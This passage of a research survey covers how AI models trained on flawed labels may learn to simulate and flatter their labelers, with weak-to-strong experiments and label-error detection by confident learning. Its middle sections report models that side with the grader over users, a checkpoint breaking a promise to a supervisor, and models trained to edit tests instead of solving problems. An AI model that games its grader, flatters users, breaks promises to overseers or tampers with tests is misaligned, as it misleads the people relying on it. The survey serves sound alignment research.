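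What a network learns also depends on more than matching the labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that networks fit simple functions earlier in training than complicated ones. If honesty is the simpler policy, training might correct some of the labelers' mistakes on its own, and experiments in which strong models learn from weaker ones give this some support. But the paper also notes that some systematic errors, mainly flattery, reward very simple rules. A model doesn't need a detailed theory of human judgment to learn that agreeing with people earns approval.

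The reduction of 119 in log loss is equivalent to about 172 bits. A learner that weighed its fit to the data against the length of its own description would report honestly if including the labeler's mistakes made that description more than 172 bits longer. "Agree with the user" could well take fewer bits than that, while a full account of how people interpret vault footage would take far more. But the learner needs to describe the mistakes only once, whereas the reduction in log loss grows with the data. With a million labels in the same proportions, it would be about 172,000 bits. Real networks don't follow this rule exactly, but it suggests that more data of the same quality favors simulating the labeler.

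Honesty might also be the more complicated policy. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that represents the vault in terms unlike any human concept. The honest reporter would then need a long translation, while the simulator could use a comparatively short description of how people reason. The simulator might not have to learn that description, because a predictor that forecasts the world well already has a model of people that the simulator could reuse. Today's language models learn from human writing, so the translation is probably shorter for them than for the imagined predictor.

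The simulator also needs to know something about the labeler. Suppose that three of every ten labelers hold a misconception and the model can't tell who labeled a question. The most likely label is still the right one, so the simulator matches no more labels than the honest reporter. If something in the input reveals the labeler, such as a name or a writing style, the simulator can repeat the misconception for only those three and match 30 more labels in every 100. Christiano and colleagues suggest, among other practical steps, using people who make different mistakes and withholding some training data from the predictor so that it can't be sure what the evaluators can notice.

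Finally, real training stops well short of the optimum, so how fast a policy spreads also matters. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to the covariance between the trait and success. In its simulations of a small policy, traits that correlated with reward became more common, even though the reward function did not include them, and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

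Suppose that in the 1,000-label example the model simulates the labeler with probability p and otherwise answers honestly. The covariance between simulating and matching the label is 0.04 × p(1 − p), which is 0.01 when p is 50% but only about 0.0004 when p is 1%. If the model almost never simulates at first, training reinforces simulation only weakly, and a short training run might end before simulation becomes common. This is probably the best reason to hope that training can still work despite a few predictable errors.

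A small number of predictable errors is less reassuring in reinforcement learning, because the model's own behavior determines what the labeler sees. If 40 of the 1,000 labels in a fixed dataset are predictably wrong, that number doesn't grow during training, but a model trained by reinforcement learning can produce more and more of the outputs that its labeler overrates. This may be why rewarding wrong answers generally does more damage than failing to reward right ones, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports, even though training can tolerate some noise in the grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function. It cites earlier work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found that reasoning about the grader became more common during a training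 run of OpenAI's o3.

### Why the vault report set data errors aside

Christiano and colleagues knew that label errors favor the simulator, but they spent most of their report on the case without errors. In a footnote, they say they saw many plausible ways to reduce errors until the training set contained none. They expected the honest reporter to be hard to learn even from perfect data, and thought that a method that could learn it would probably tolerate a few errors. It also seemed easier to solve the error-free problem first.

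Theorem 5.2 supports Christiano and colleagues' view that clean data would not be enough. Their hope that some errors can be tolerated is reasonable, but the calculation in bits suggests a limit. A method whose bias toward honesty has a fixed strength can outweigh only a fixed number of predictable errors, so the acceptable error rate falls as the dataset grows. Methods that learn from fewer examples would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend them, but with the caveat that some save data by letting the reporter share the predictor's internal machinery, which could make it easier to reuse the predictor's model of people.

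In the essay *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was tentatively optimistic about handling bad labels in the machine learning of the time but expected trouble with sufficiently powerful systems. Yudkowsky argues that the best possible predictor of a person's labels will always include a model of that person. Theorem 5.1 supports this for an optimal predictor of labels that contain learnable mistakes. Christiano and colleagues think developers can remove those mistakes, and this is largely where they and Yudkowsky disagree.

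Their main proposal is to stop treating every departure from the human answer as an error. For each answer A, the system generates an alternative A′. The model receives a penalty of 1 if a person finds A unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise. Suppose labelers in the 1,000-label example would have doubts about 30 of the 40 predictable errors. The honest reporter would no longer be penalized on those 30, and the simulator's lead would shrink to 10. The method works less well for probabilities. If the diamond stays in the vault, it isn't obvious that a 10% forecast of that outcome was unambiguously worse than a 90% forecast.

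The remaining 10 are mistakes that labelers make with confidence. An AI critic could point out how the labelers might be wrong, which Christiano and colleagues think should be fairly easy for a system that can predict both the truth and the human judgment. They aim for as few as one confident mistake in a billion labels, and think this is achievable if people are allowed to decline to judge most cases. But a sufficiently sophisticated AI might be able to make people doubt anything, so they would rely on other oversight methods, such as debate between AI systems, to prevent that.

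Developers would also recheck the labels that do most to turn the model into a simulator. To find these labels, they need test questions on which the honest reporter and the simulator are known to disagree. They can then use the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each training label shifts the model's answers to those questions, and either discard the most influential labels or examine them more carefully. In the 1,000-label example, this search would need to find only the 40 predictable errors among the 100 wrong labels.

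## Whether trained models copy errors they can recognize

If the argument is right, a model trained on flawed labels should repeat the mistakes it can predict and correct the rest. Testing this requires a labeler whose mistakes are known and a model capable of better answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) met both conditions by having a small language model label the data for a much larger one.

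### A small model as the labeler

The researchers worked at OpenAI with a family of models related to GPT-4. The largest had taken about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For each task, they trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, mistakes included. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Another copy of the large model trained on correct answers instead, which gave a ceiling for the student. Their main measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

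PGR = (student's accuracy − labeler's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − labeler's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its labeler, and a PGR of 100% means it does as well as it would with correct labels. In one test, AlexNet, an early image classifier, labeled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A simple classifier built on a stronger network reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's. With AlexNet's labels, it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and what it achieved with correct labels, a PGR of 41.5%.

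A student that perfectly imitated its labeler, errors included, would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0, and almost every student did better than that. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from about zero with the weakest labelers to over 40% when labeler and student were close in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap. This is discouraging because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

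These results depend on stopping early. With unlimited data, a student that fitted its labels perfectly would copy every predictable error. Burns and colleagues trained on limited data for a small number of passes, and when the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires gold labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and also warns against training too long on a weak model's labels.

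### Copied errors and shared errors

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students agreed with their labelers. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the labeler's accuracy. If a labeler is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the two must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions.

The researchers concluded that students imitated some of the labeler's errors. But a student can also give the labeler's wrong answer because it would have made that mistake anyway. The language tasks had only two possible answers, so whenever both models were wrong, they agreed. Larger students agreed less often with their labelers' mistakes, which surprised the researchers, since a larger model should find it easier to imitate a small one. This could happen even if larger students were just as prone to copying. In a made-up example, the labeler makes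 300 errors, and each student copies 45% of the ones it would have avoided if trained on correct labels. A larger student would have avoided more of them, so it repeats fewer in total.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler's errors | 300 | 300 |
| Errors the student would make even with correct labels | 100 | 40 |
| Errors it would have avoided but copies | 90 | 117 |
| Total agreement with the labeler's errors | 190 (63%) | 157 (52%) |

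The larger student agrees with fewer of the labeler's errors, but it copies more errors that it would have avoided on its own. Burns and colleagues split their agreement figures by whether the labeler was right, not by whether the student would have been right without the labels, so those figures don't separate copied errors from ones the student would have made anyway.

PGR measures copying better than agreement does, because comparing the student with its own ceiling mostly cancels the errors the student would have made anyway. On the language tasks, PGR rose with the student's size, so larger students probably copied a smaller share of the avoidable errors. On chess, larger students agreed less with their labelers but had a lower PGR, so falling agreement isn't good evidence that a student is correcting its labeler.

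### The same number of errors, arranged differently

Some of the paper's most useful experiments, in an appendix, keep the number of wrong labels fixed and vary which labels are wrong.

In one experiment, researchers recorded a language model's internal activations on science questions with proposed answers, then trained simple classifiers on them. Some classifiers, the labelers, used only part of the activations and labeled the data for others, the students, which used all of them. A student could therefore reproduce its labeler exactly by ignoring the extra activations, and the students improved little on their labelers. When the researchers instead trained students on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the labelers' accuracy, the students became far more accurate than their labels.

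In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a classifier that used 300 numbers. The students were about as accurate as that classifier had been before the flips. They had learned to ignore the random flips but had kept the classifier's predictable errors, as expected from the argument. However, these students had no answers of their own before training, so an error was detectable only in the sense that a student trained on correct labels would have learned to avoid it.

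Burns and colleagues also made several sets of wrong labels for their language tasks, all with the same error rate. They flipped labels either at random or on one kind of question: the longest, the shortest, those where the ceiling model was least confident, or those where it was most confidently right. Student performance varied widely between the sets. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than they learned the small model's natural errors. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

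The two sets based on the ceiling model's confidence come closest to separating detectable errors from shared ones. A model that is confidently right about a question can detect a flipped label, while an error on a question that is hard for it is more likely to be shared. But flipping labels where the model is most confident could also make the errors predictable, because a student could learn to reverse its answer whenever it is highly confident. A cleaner experiment would vary whether the student can detect the errors while keeping them equally predictable.

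The researchers also ran the reverse test, leaving the labels unchanged but making them easier to predict. They added the labeler's verdict to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The students could have known as much about the subject as before, but copying the labels, including the mistakes, was now trivial.

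This is the paper's strongest support for the claim that predictability matters. It is less informative about how a model would treat a labeler who doesn't reveal an opinion. The students only had to learn to repeat a word in the question, which is closer to flattery than to working out what a person would conclude from camera footage.

Burns and colleagues expected future models to be better at predicting people than their student models were at predicting small models, which would make their main results too optimistic. The student models were also pretrained on a great deal of human writing, including correct answers of the kind the researchers wanted. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out of a model. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because its stronger networks were pretrained without labels.

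### Which errors a student corrects

Theorists have since tried to explain which errors a student will correct. One approach starts from the misfit, which is how much the trained student still disagrees with its labeler.

For squared error, the basic result is geometric. Picture each possible student as a point in a region with no dents, with the truth inside the region and the labeler outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the labeler. At that point, the lines to the labeler and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, so

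labeler's error ≥ student's error + disagreement between student and labeler,

where each term is an average squared distance. If the labeler's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves a similar result for losses that compare probability distributions.

The guaranteed gain comes from labeler errors that the student can't fit. If the student can reproduce the labeler exactly, their disagreement is zero and there is no guaranteed gain. The result also requires that the student be able to represent the correct labels. Otherwise, the student might disagree with the labeler because the student is wrong.

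Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to features that the model already represents. Suppose a labeler judges loan applications by income alone because it doesn't represent debt. A student model trained on these labels may represent both, but it can fit the labels by giving debt no weight, so it copies mistakes that correct labels would have taught it to avoid. In their theory, the labeler's errors harm the student most when they involve something that the student represents well and the labeler doesn't.

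Xue and colleagues measure the damage from wrong labels as the average squared difference between the student model's predictions and those of the same model trained on correct labels. This separates errors copied from the labels from errors that both versions make, which don't count. The theory also allows for "benign overfitting", in which a student memorizes wrong training labels without repeating the mistakes on new questions.

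A score derived from the theory uses the internal representations of the labeler and the student but needs no correct labels. It correlated strongly with students' performance in experiments on eight datasets, with 150 small molecular models and 52 language models. The score could help developers choose a model as labeler. It is harder to apply when the labeler is a person, since nobody has a comparable record of a person's internal representations.

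### Models that side with the grader

A low PGR shows that a student has picked up its labeler's errors, but not whether it has a general policy of giving whatever answers the labeler would approve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a more direct test, in which researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and checked whether its behavior changed too.

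The researchers trained the model on invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set of these documents, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds lists in a single compact expression, while users prefer loops. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences reversed. If the first copy writes compact expressions more often than the second, the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

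Each set of documents had to describe both parties because, in early experiments that described only one, models treated the other as wanting the same thing. The researchers also could not state the preferences in the prompt instead, because models sometimes identified the test. One model chose the users' preference because it predicted that graders would reward that choice.

The researchers first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. When the tasks set the grader against users, the grader-pleasing version favored the grader by 81 percentage points. But on the three other coding tests, the user-pleasing version slightly favored the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to how they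 trained that version, which is plausible because the original model already leaned toward the grader.

They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European laws. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. If later checkpoints had merely become better at learning from documents, their behavior should have changed more in those conflicts too.

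In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader valued finishing the task and leadership valued honesty, and 9% of the time when the preferences were reversed. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. Their main effect was to make it break the promise less often when they said that the grader rewarded honesty.

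Two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also focused more on the grader than their original versions did. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained the models, which learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

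This is good evidence that training can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader, which a labeler simulator must also do. But the experiment doesn't test whether the model copies label errors. Most of the conflicts concerned coding style, where there was no right answer, and the model learned what the grader wanted from the documents, whereas a labeler simulator has to work out what the labeler will get wrong. The researchers also didn't measure how many of o3's original training scores were mistaken, so the trend could have come from scores that were all correct, which is consistent with the formal theorems.

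The trend comes from one training run. In the first attempt to find it elsewhere, vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This is some evidence against the idea that all such training makes models favor the grader. But the original researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results, and they warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

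The variety of training tasks might also matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it starts out very rare. A trick that works in only one of a hundred equally common environments is reinforced in 1% of the training, whereas finding out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in every environment.

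If the prediction is right, varied training would favor learning to simulate labelers in general over learning each mistake separately. That would complicate the proposal by Christiano and colleagues to use labelers who make different mistakes. If the model can tell the labelers apart, the variety might teach it to identify the labeler first and then adjust its answer.

### Training with less incentive to copy

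Several methods try to reduce the reward for copying a labeler's mistakes. The most successful one in Burns and colleagues' language experiments adds a second term to the loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, label) + α · CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, and the student's own answer is its current prediction turned into a firm "yes" or "no". The weight α starts at 0 and rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students. Once α reaches 0.75, if the label is a firm "no" and the student leans toward "yes", the combined target is 75% "yes" and 25% "no". The label still makes the student less confident but no longer pushes it all the way to the labeler's answer.

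For the smallest labeler and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, the student matched the true answers more often than the labels it had trained on. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was not much larger than the labeler, probably because it supports the student's answer whether the student or the label is wrong. It works best when most disagreements are the labeler's errors. It also requires an estimate of how often each answer should occur, which is practical only when there are few possible answers.

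Developers could instead discard labels that look unreliable. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels the small model was most confident about. This helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had more success with math problems. They had a small model answer each problem ten times, used its most common answer as the label, and kept the problem only if that answer came up often enough.

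Filtering raised PGR on grade-school problems from 7% to 99% when the labeler was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the student was a 70-billion-parameter one. The student's accuracy rose less, from 75.2% to 80.3%, because the gap between labeler and ceiling was only about 5.6 percentage points. On harder competition problems, PGR rose from 36% to 113%, so the student did better than a model trained on the reference answers.

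Stricter filtering kept making the labels more accurate, but past a certain point the students got worse. The filter was removing hard problems. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average difficulty of the remaining competition problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Burns and colleagues had found that chess models trained only on easy puzzles, with correct solutions, did no better on hard puzzles than before training, and sometimes did slightly worse.

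To recover the hard problems, Shi and colleagues had the newly trained student answer the ones they had discarded. They kept the answers it gave consistently, added them to the training set, and trained a fresh copy of the large model on the combined set. PGR on the grade-school problems rose to 120%, and the training problems became more varied and difficult again.

The study shows that more accurate labels help if they cover enough hard problems. It doesn't show whether the student copied a smaller share of the errors it could detect, because the filter changed both the error rate and the mix of problems. The filter may also miss the errors that matter most. If the small model makes the same mistake in all ten attempts, the wrong label passes with a perfect consistency score, and a consistent mistake is probably easier to predict than an occasional one. The second stage similarly keeps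 the mistakes that the student makes consistently.

In another approach, label refinement, the strong model sees examples with weak labels and writes better labels for training. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyze this method in a setting where a model infers the task before answering. Flawed examples can make it infer a partly wrong task. If the examples combine clear explanations with bad arithmetic, for instance, the model might infer that the task is to explain well and calculate badly. Under their assumptions, both refinement and direct training on the weak labels leave some error however much data there is. They show that a better procedure exists in principle, but it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

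*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* leaves the flawed feedback in place and tells the model what is wrong with it. In the first of its two experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from political articles written from four slanted viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. Each training prompt was labeled with the article's viewpoint. At test time, the prompt instead carried the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. Random labels gave 49.4%, so the benefit came from the content of the labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the correct labels prevented slightly less than half of the drop.

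The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, and might have favored that model's style. But all the trained versions learned from the same articles, so this probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

The second experiment used errors the model could certainly detect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing with the user. When the answer was right, the model earned 1 or s points, whichever was larger, for agreeing and nothing for objecting. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator was swayed.

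If s was spread evenly over that range, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as objecting to it. A model that didn't know s therefore had no incentive to object, and even a little doubt about the sum made agreement the better choice. The model trained without labels was right only 51.5% of the time. When training prompts included a label giving the evaluator's suggestibility, and test prompts set it to 0%, average accuracy rose to 73.8%, but the model learned to use the label in only six of the nine training runs. In the other three, it stayed as agreeable as the original model.

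This is a weaker test of generalization than the first experiment, because honesty already earned more reward whenever s was below 1. The model had to extend a pattern from evaluators who were hard to sway to one who couldn't be swayed at all. In the political experiment, none of the training examples was unbiased. But in both cases, the researchers could describe the evaluator's flaw and vary it during training. Developers can't write such descriptions for a mistake they don't know their labelers are making.

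## Confident learning

To find predictable label errors, developers have to choose which labels to recheck, because they can rarely recheck them all. Confident learning is a widely used method for making that choice. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) combined several earlier ideas into one algorithm in *Confident Learning* and released it in an open-source package called cleanlab. The algorithm needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with any classifier and with text, images or sound.

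### From probabilities to flags

The probabilities have to be out-of-sample. Developers usually split the data into several parts, train a model on all but one, and have it predict the labels of the part left out. They repeat this until every item has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it. This gives a probability p̂(ỹ = j; x) for each item x and each class j, where ỹ is the label in the dataset, right or wrong. Since the model learned from the dataset's labels, this probability is an estimate of how likely the dataset is to label x as j, and the algorithm tries to infer the correct label from it.

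Each class j then gets a threshold:

t_j = average of p̂(ỹ = j; x) over all items labeled j

Using a separate threshold for each class helps when a model is generally less confident about one class than another. With a single threshold, a detector can wrongly flag a rare class as badly labeled, as happened in Chibane and colleagues' toy dataset.

Next, the algorithm fills in a table called the confident joint. An item with label i goes into row i and column j if its probability for class j is at least the threshold t_j. If an item reaches the threshold for several classes, it goes to the most probable of them, and if it reaches none, the algorithm leaves it out. Items on the diagonal have labels that look right, and those off it are suspected errors.

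Because some items are left out, the algorithm rescales each row so that it adds up to the actual number of items with that label, then divides every entry by the size of the dataset. The result estimates how often each true class occurs with each label. The entries off the diagonal add up to the estimated error rate.

The simplest version flags every item off the diagonal. Other versions use the table only to decide how many items to flag. For example, if the table implies that 50 memos are labeled "letter", one version flags the 50 items labeled "letter" whose probability of "memo" exceeds their probability of "letter" by the most.

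### An example with ten pages

Suppose an archive has ten scanned pages, six labeled "letter" and four labeled "memo".

| Page | Label | Probability of "letter" | Probability of "memo" | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | letter | 0.95 | 0.05 | letter |
| 2 | letter | 0.95 | 0.05 | letter |
| 3 | letter | 0.90 | 0.10 | letter |
| 4 | letter | 0.90 | 0.10 | letter |
| 5 | letter | 0.52 | 0.48 | memo |
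| 6 | letter | 0.28 | 0.72 | memo |
| 7 | memo | 0.25 | 0.75 | memo |
| 8 | memo | 0.40 | 0.60 | memo |
| 9 | memo | 0.60 | 0.40 | left out |
| 10 | memo | 0.95 | 0.05 | letter |

The threshold for "letter" is the average probability of "letter" on the first six pages, which is 4.50 / 6 = 0.75. The threshold for "memo" is the average probability of "memo" on the last four, which is 1.80 / 4 = 0.45. Pages 5 and 6 miss the threshold for their own label and reach the other one, and so does page 10. Page 9 reaches neither. The confident joint is therefore:

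| | Probably a letter | Probably a memo |
|---|---|---|
| **Labeled "letter"** | 4 | 2 |
| **Labeled "memo"** | 1 | 2 |

The first row already adds up to six. The second row counts only three of the four memos, so the algorithm multiplies it by 4/3, which turns the 1 into 1.33 and the 2 into 2.67. The estimated error rate is (2 + 1.33) / 10, or about 33%, and the algorithm flags pages 5, 6 and 10.

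A simpler detector would flag pages 6, 9 and 10, the pages where the more probable class differs from the label. Confident learning does not flag page 9, because 60% is low for a letter. It does flag page 5, even though "letter" is slightly more probable, because 48% is high for a memo.

### The assumption about noise

To infer true labels from predicted ones, confident learning assumes that the noise is class-dependent, meaning that every memo has the same chance of being labeled "letter", whatever it looks like. If clerks mislabel 20% of memos at random, a good model can recognize a memo but can't tell which ones the clerks got wrong, so it gives every memo about an 80% probability of "memo". A memo mislabeled "letter" stands out because its probabilities look like those of other memos.

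Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if three conditions hold. The model's probabilities must equal the true labeling rates, each class must get its correct label more often than any wrong one, and each label must be more common in its own class than in any other. A second theorem allows errors in the probabilities, roughly as long as each probability stays on the right side of its threshold.

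Now suppose the clerks file every memo on headed paper as a letter. A model trained on their labels learns that headed paper means "letter" and gives these memos a 95% probability of being letters, so confident learning flags none of them. The memos also raise the threshold for "letter" a little, because the model is confident about them.

The paper defends the assumption by noting that people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. That is a good reason to think that the true class matters, but it doesn't rule out other factors. Human errors seem to depend partly on the particular item, as Gu and colleagues found.

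When the assumption holds, the method works well. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at a set rate for each pair of classes. The basic version found 84% to 91% of the flipped labels, with a precision of 67% to 78%. With 40% of the labels flipped, removing the flagged images before training raised a network's accuracy from about 60% to about 87%. But the researchers had generated this noise to fit the assumption, so the results are weak evidence of how many human errors the method finds.

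"Confident Learning: Estimating Uncertainty in Dataset Labels" also applies the method to the real labels of ImageNet. The confident joint counted 645 images labeled "projectile" that looked like missiles, and it revealed that ImageNet has two classes called "maillot". When people checked 500 of the flagged images, 58% had a wrong label, showed more than one class or belonged to overlapping classes.

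### Ten benchmarks

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten popular datasets and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels in such datasets are wrong. Five paid crowd workers checked each item the method flagged and chose the given label, the model's alternative, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it.

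Workers checked every flag in eight of the datasets and a random sample in the two largest. They confirmed 51% of the flags on average, ranging from 15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 90% for AudioSet's sound clips. For ImageNet, they confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 flags. Many of these had no clear correction, and a majority of workers preferred the model's alternative in only 1,428 of them.

Some of the false alarms were unusual examples of their class. One photograph labeled "airplane" showed a runway from inside the cockpit, and another false alarm was a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine. The model gives such an image a high probability for another class, and if that probability reaches the other class's threshold, confident learning flags the correct label.

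These checks measure precision but not recall, because the workers saw only the labels that the method had flagged. For nine of the ten datasets, nobody checked the unflagged labels, so the method could have missed few errors or many. The 3.3% is therefore a lower bound.

Experts examined 934 flagged ImageNet images and 1,000 unflagged ones, spending about 67 seconds on each image, compared with five for crowd workers. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet's images had no flag, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that the method missed errors in about 14% of the whole dataset, and that the true error rate is near 20%, not 6%. On these figures, confident learning found only about a quarter of the errors. More than half the missed errors were in photographs showing both the labeled class and another. If we count only errors with a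 single clear correction, the share it found rises to about 40%.

The study also gives an early sign that better models might be worse at detecting label errors. The researchers compared 34 models on the 1,428 ImageNet images with a clear correction. NASNet-large, which matched the original labels best, gave the wrong label for 19.6% of the images and the corrected one for 66.3%. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, had the best result, giving the wrong label for 6.5% and the corrected one for 82.4%. None of the models had trained on these images, so the larger ones weren't simply recalling their labels. The comparison probably favors ResNet-18 somewhat, because a related model had proposed the corrections. But the result fits the researchers' hypothesis that larger models learn more of the labelers' habits.

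### Ranking by loss, and labels a model has memorized

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by Using Pre-Trained Language Models*, use a simpler method. They fine-tune a pretrained language model on the task and rank the items by its loss, highest first. An item has a loss of 4.6 if the model gives its label a probability of 1%, so it comes before an item whose label gets 50%, which has a loss of 0.69. In the ten-page example, the top three would be pages 10, 6 and 9. A ranking doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, so the user has to decide where to stop checking.

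The main advantage of this approach is that the model has already learned a good deal about language before it is trained on the labels, so it may detect mistakes that the labels alone would never reveal. Fine-tuning works against this because it trains the model to match the labels, including the wrong ones.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly a model's predictions can expose label errors when the model was trained on the labels it is checking. The experiments used CIFAR-10N, which adds labels from ordinary people to the CIFAR-10 photographs. In its noisiest version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. After two passes through the data, wrong labels had clearly higher losses than right ones. After forty passes, the models reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels, so comparing their predictions with the labels exposed no more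 than 1% of the errors. Even then, a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Their own method examines which of the network's weights each image would change if training continued. A cat labeled "dog" produces a pattern typical of neither cats nor dogs, but relabeling it "cat" produces a pattern that fits the cat class. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the method flagged 61% to 72% of the label errors with at least 97% precision, using a model that had already memorized those errors. The method still compares each image with class averages computed from the suspect labels, so a consistent mistake could distort the averages too.

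Confident learning avoids the memorization problem by training additional models and using their predictions for images they weren't trained on. In a comparison using four such models, Li and colleagues found that confident learning separated right from wrong labels about as well as their own method, but flagged wrong labels less precisely and took about 100 times as much computation. Removing the flagged images and retraining improved accuracy by similar amounts with either method.

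Out-of-sample predictions don't help when the model has learned a rule, such as "headed paper means letter", because the rule also applies to pages outside the training set. Confident learning did well on CIFAR-10N labels with a 40% error rate, which suggests that few of those errors follow such rules.

### The tobacco archive

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) tested confident learning on a dataset in which many mistakes do follow rules. They surveyed 34 papers that report document classification results on RVL-CDIP, and 23 used no other dataset for that task. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, including letters, memos, invoices and budgets. The pages come from internal records that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Library staff probably assigned the categories, and the dataset's 2015 release didn't define them.

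Larson and Leach had to define the categories before they could count errors. They read 1,000 pages from each category and described what they found. When the same sort of page appeared in two categories, they generally assigned it to the one where it was more common. Checks, for example, made up 8.8% of the budget pages they read and 3.8% of the invoices, so they assigned checks to "budget".

Seven undergraduate volunteers then reviewed all 400,000 pages over about two years. They worked in batches of 1,000 pages from a single category and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page met that category's definition. The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure" answer and a sample of the "yes" answers, and revised the definitions when reviewers found cases the definitions didn't cover. On a sample of 1,500 pages, agreement between reviewers was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1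 is perfect.

The reviewers found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong and remained unsure about another 1.0%. About 5.2% of the pages fitted none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. Error rates ranged from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. In some categories, most of the misplaced pages came from one other category. Of the 3,878 "letters" that belonged in another category, 84% were memos, and of the 2,129 such "invoices", 87% were budgets.

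Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 pages of the test split, where the review had found 4,719 labels (11.8%) to be wrong or uncertain. The probabilities came from eleven models trained on the original labels of other pages.

| | Range across the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Estimated share of wrong labels | 2.0% to 6.0% |
| Share of labels flagged | 2.2% to 6.6% |
| Precision of the flags | 39.7% to 57.1% |
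| Recall of the flags | 10.5% to 22.8% |

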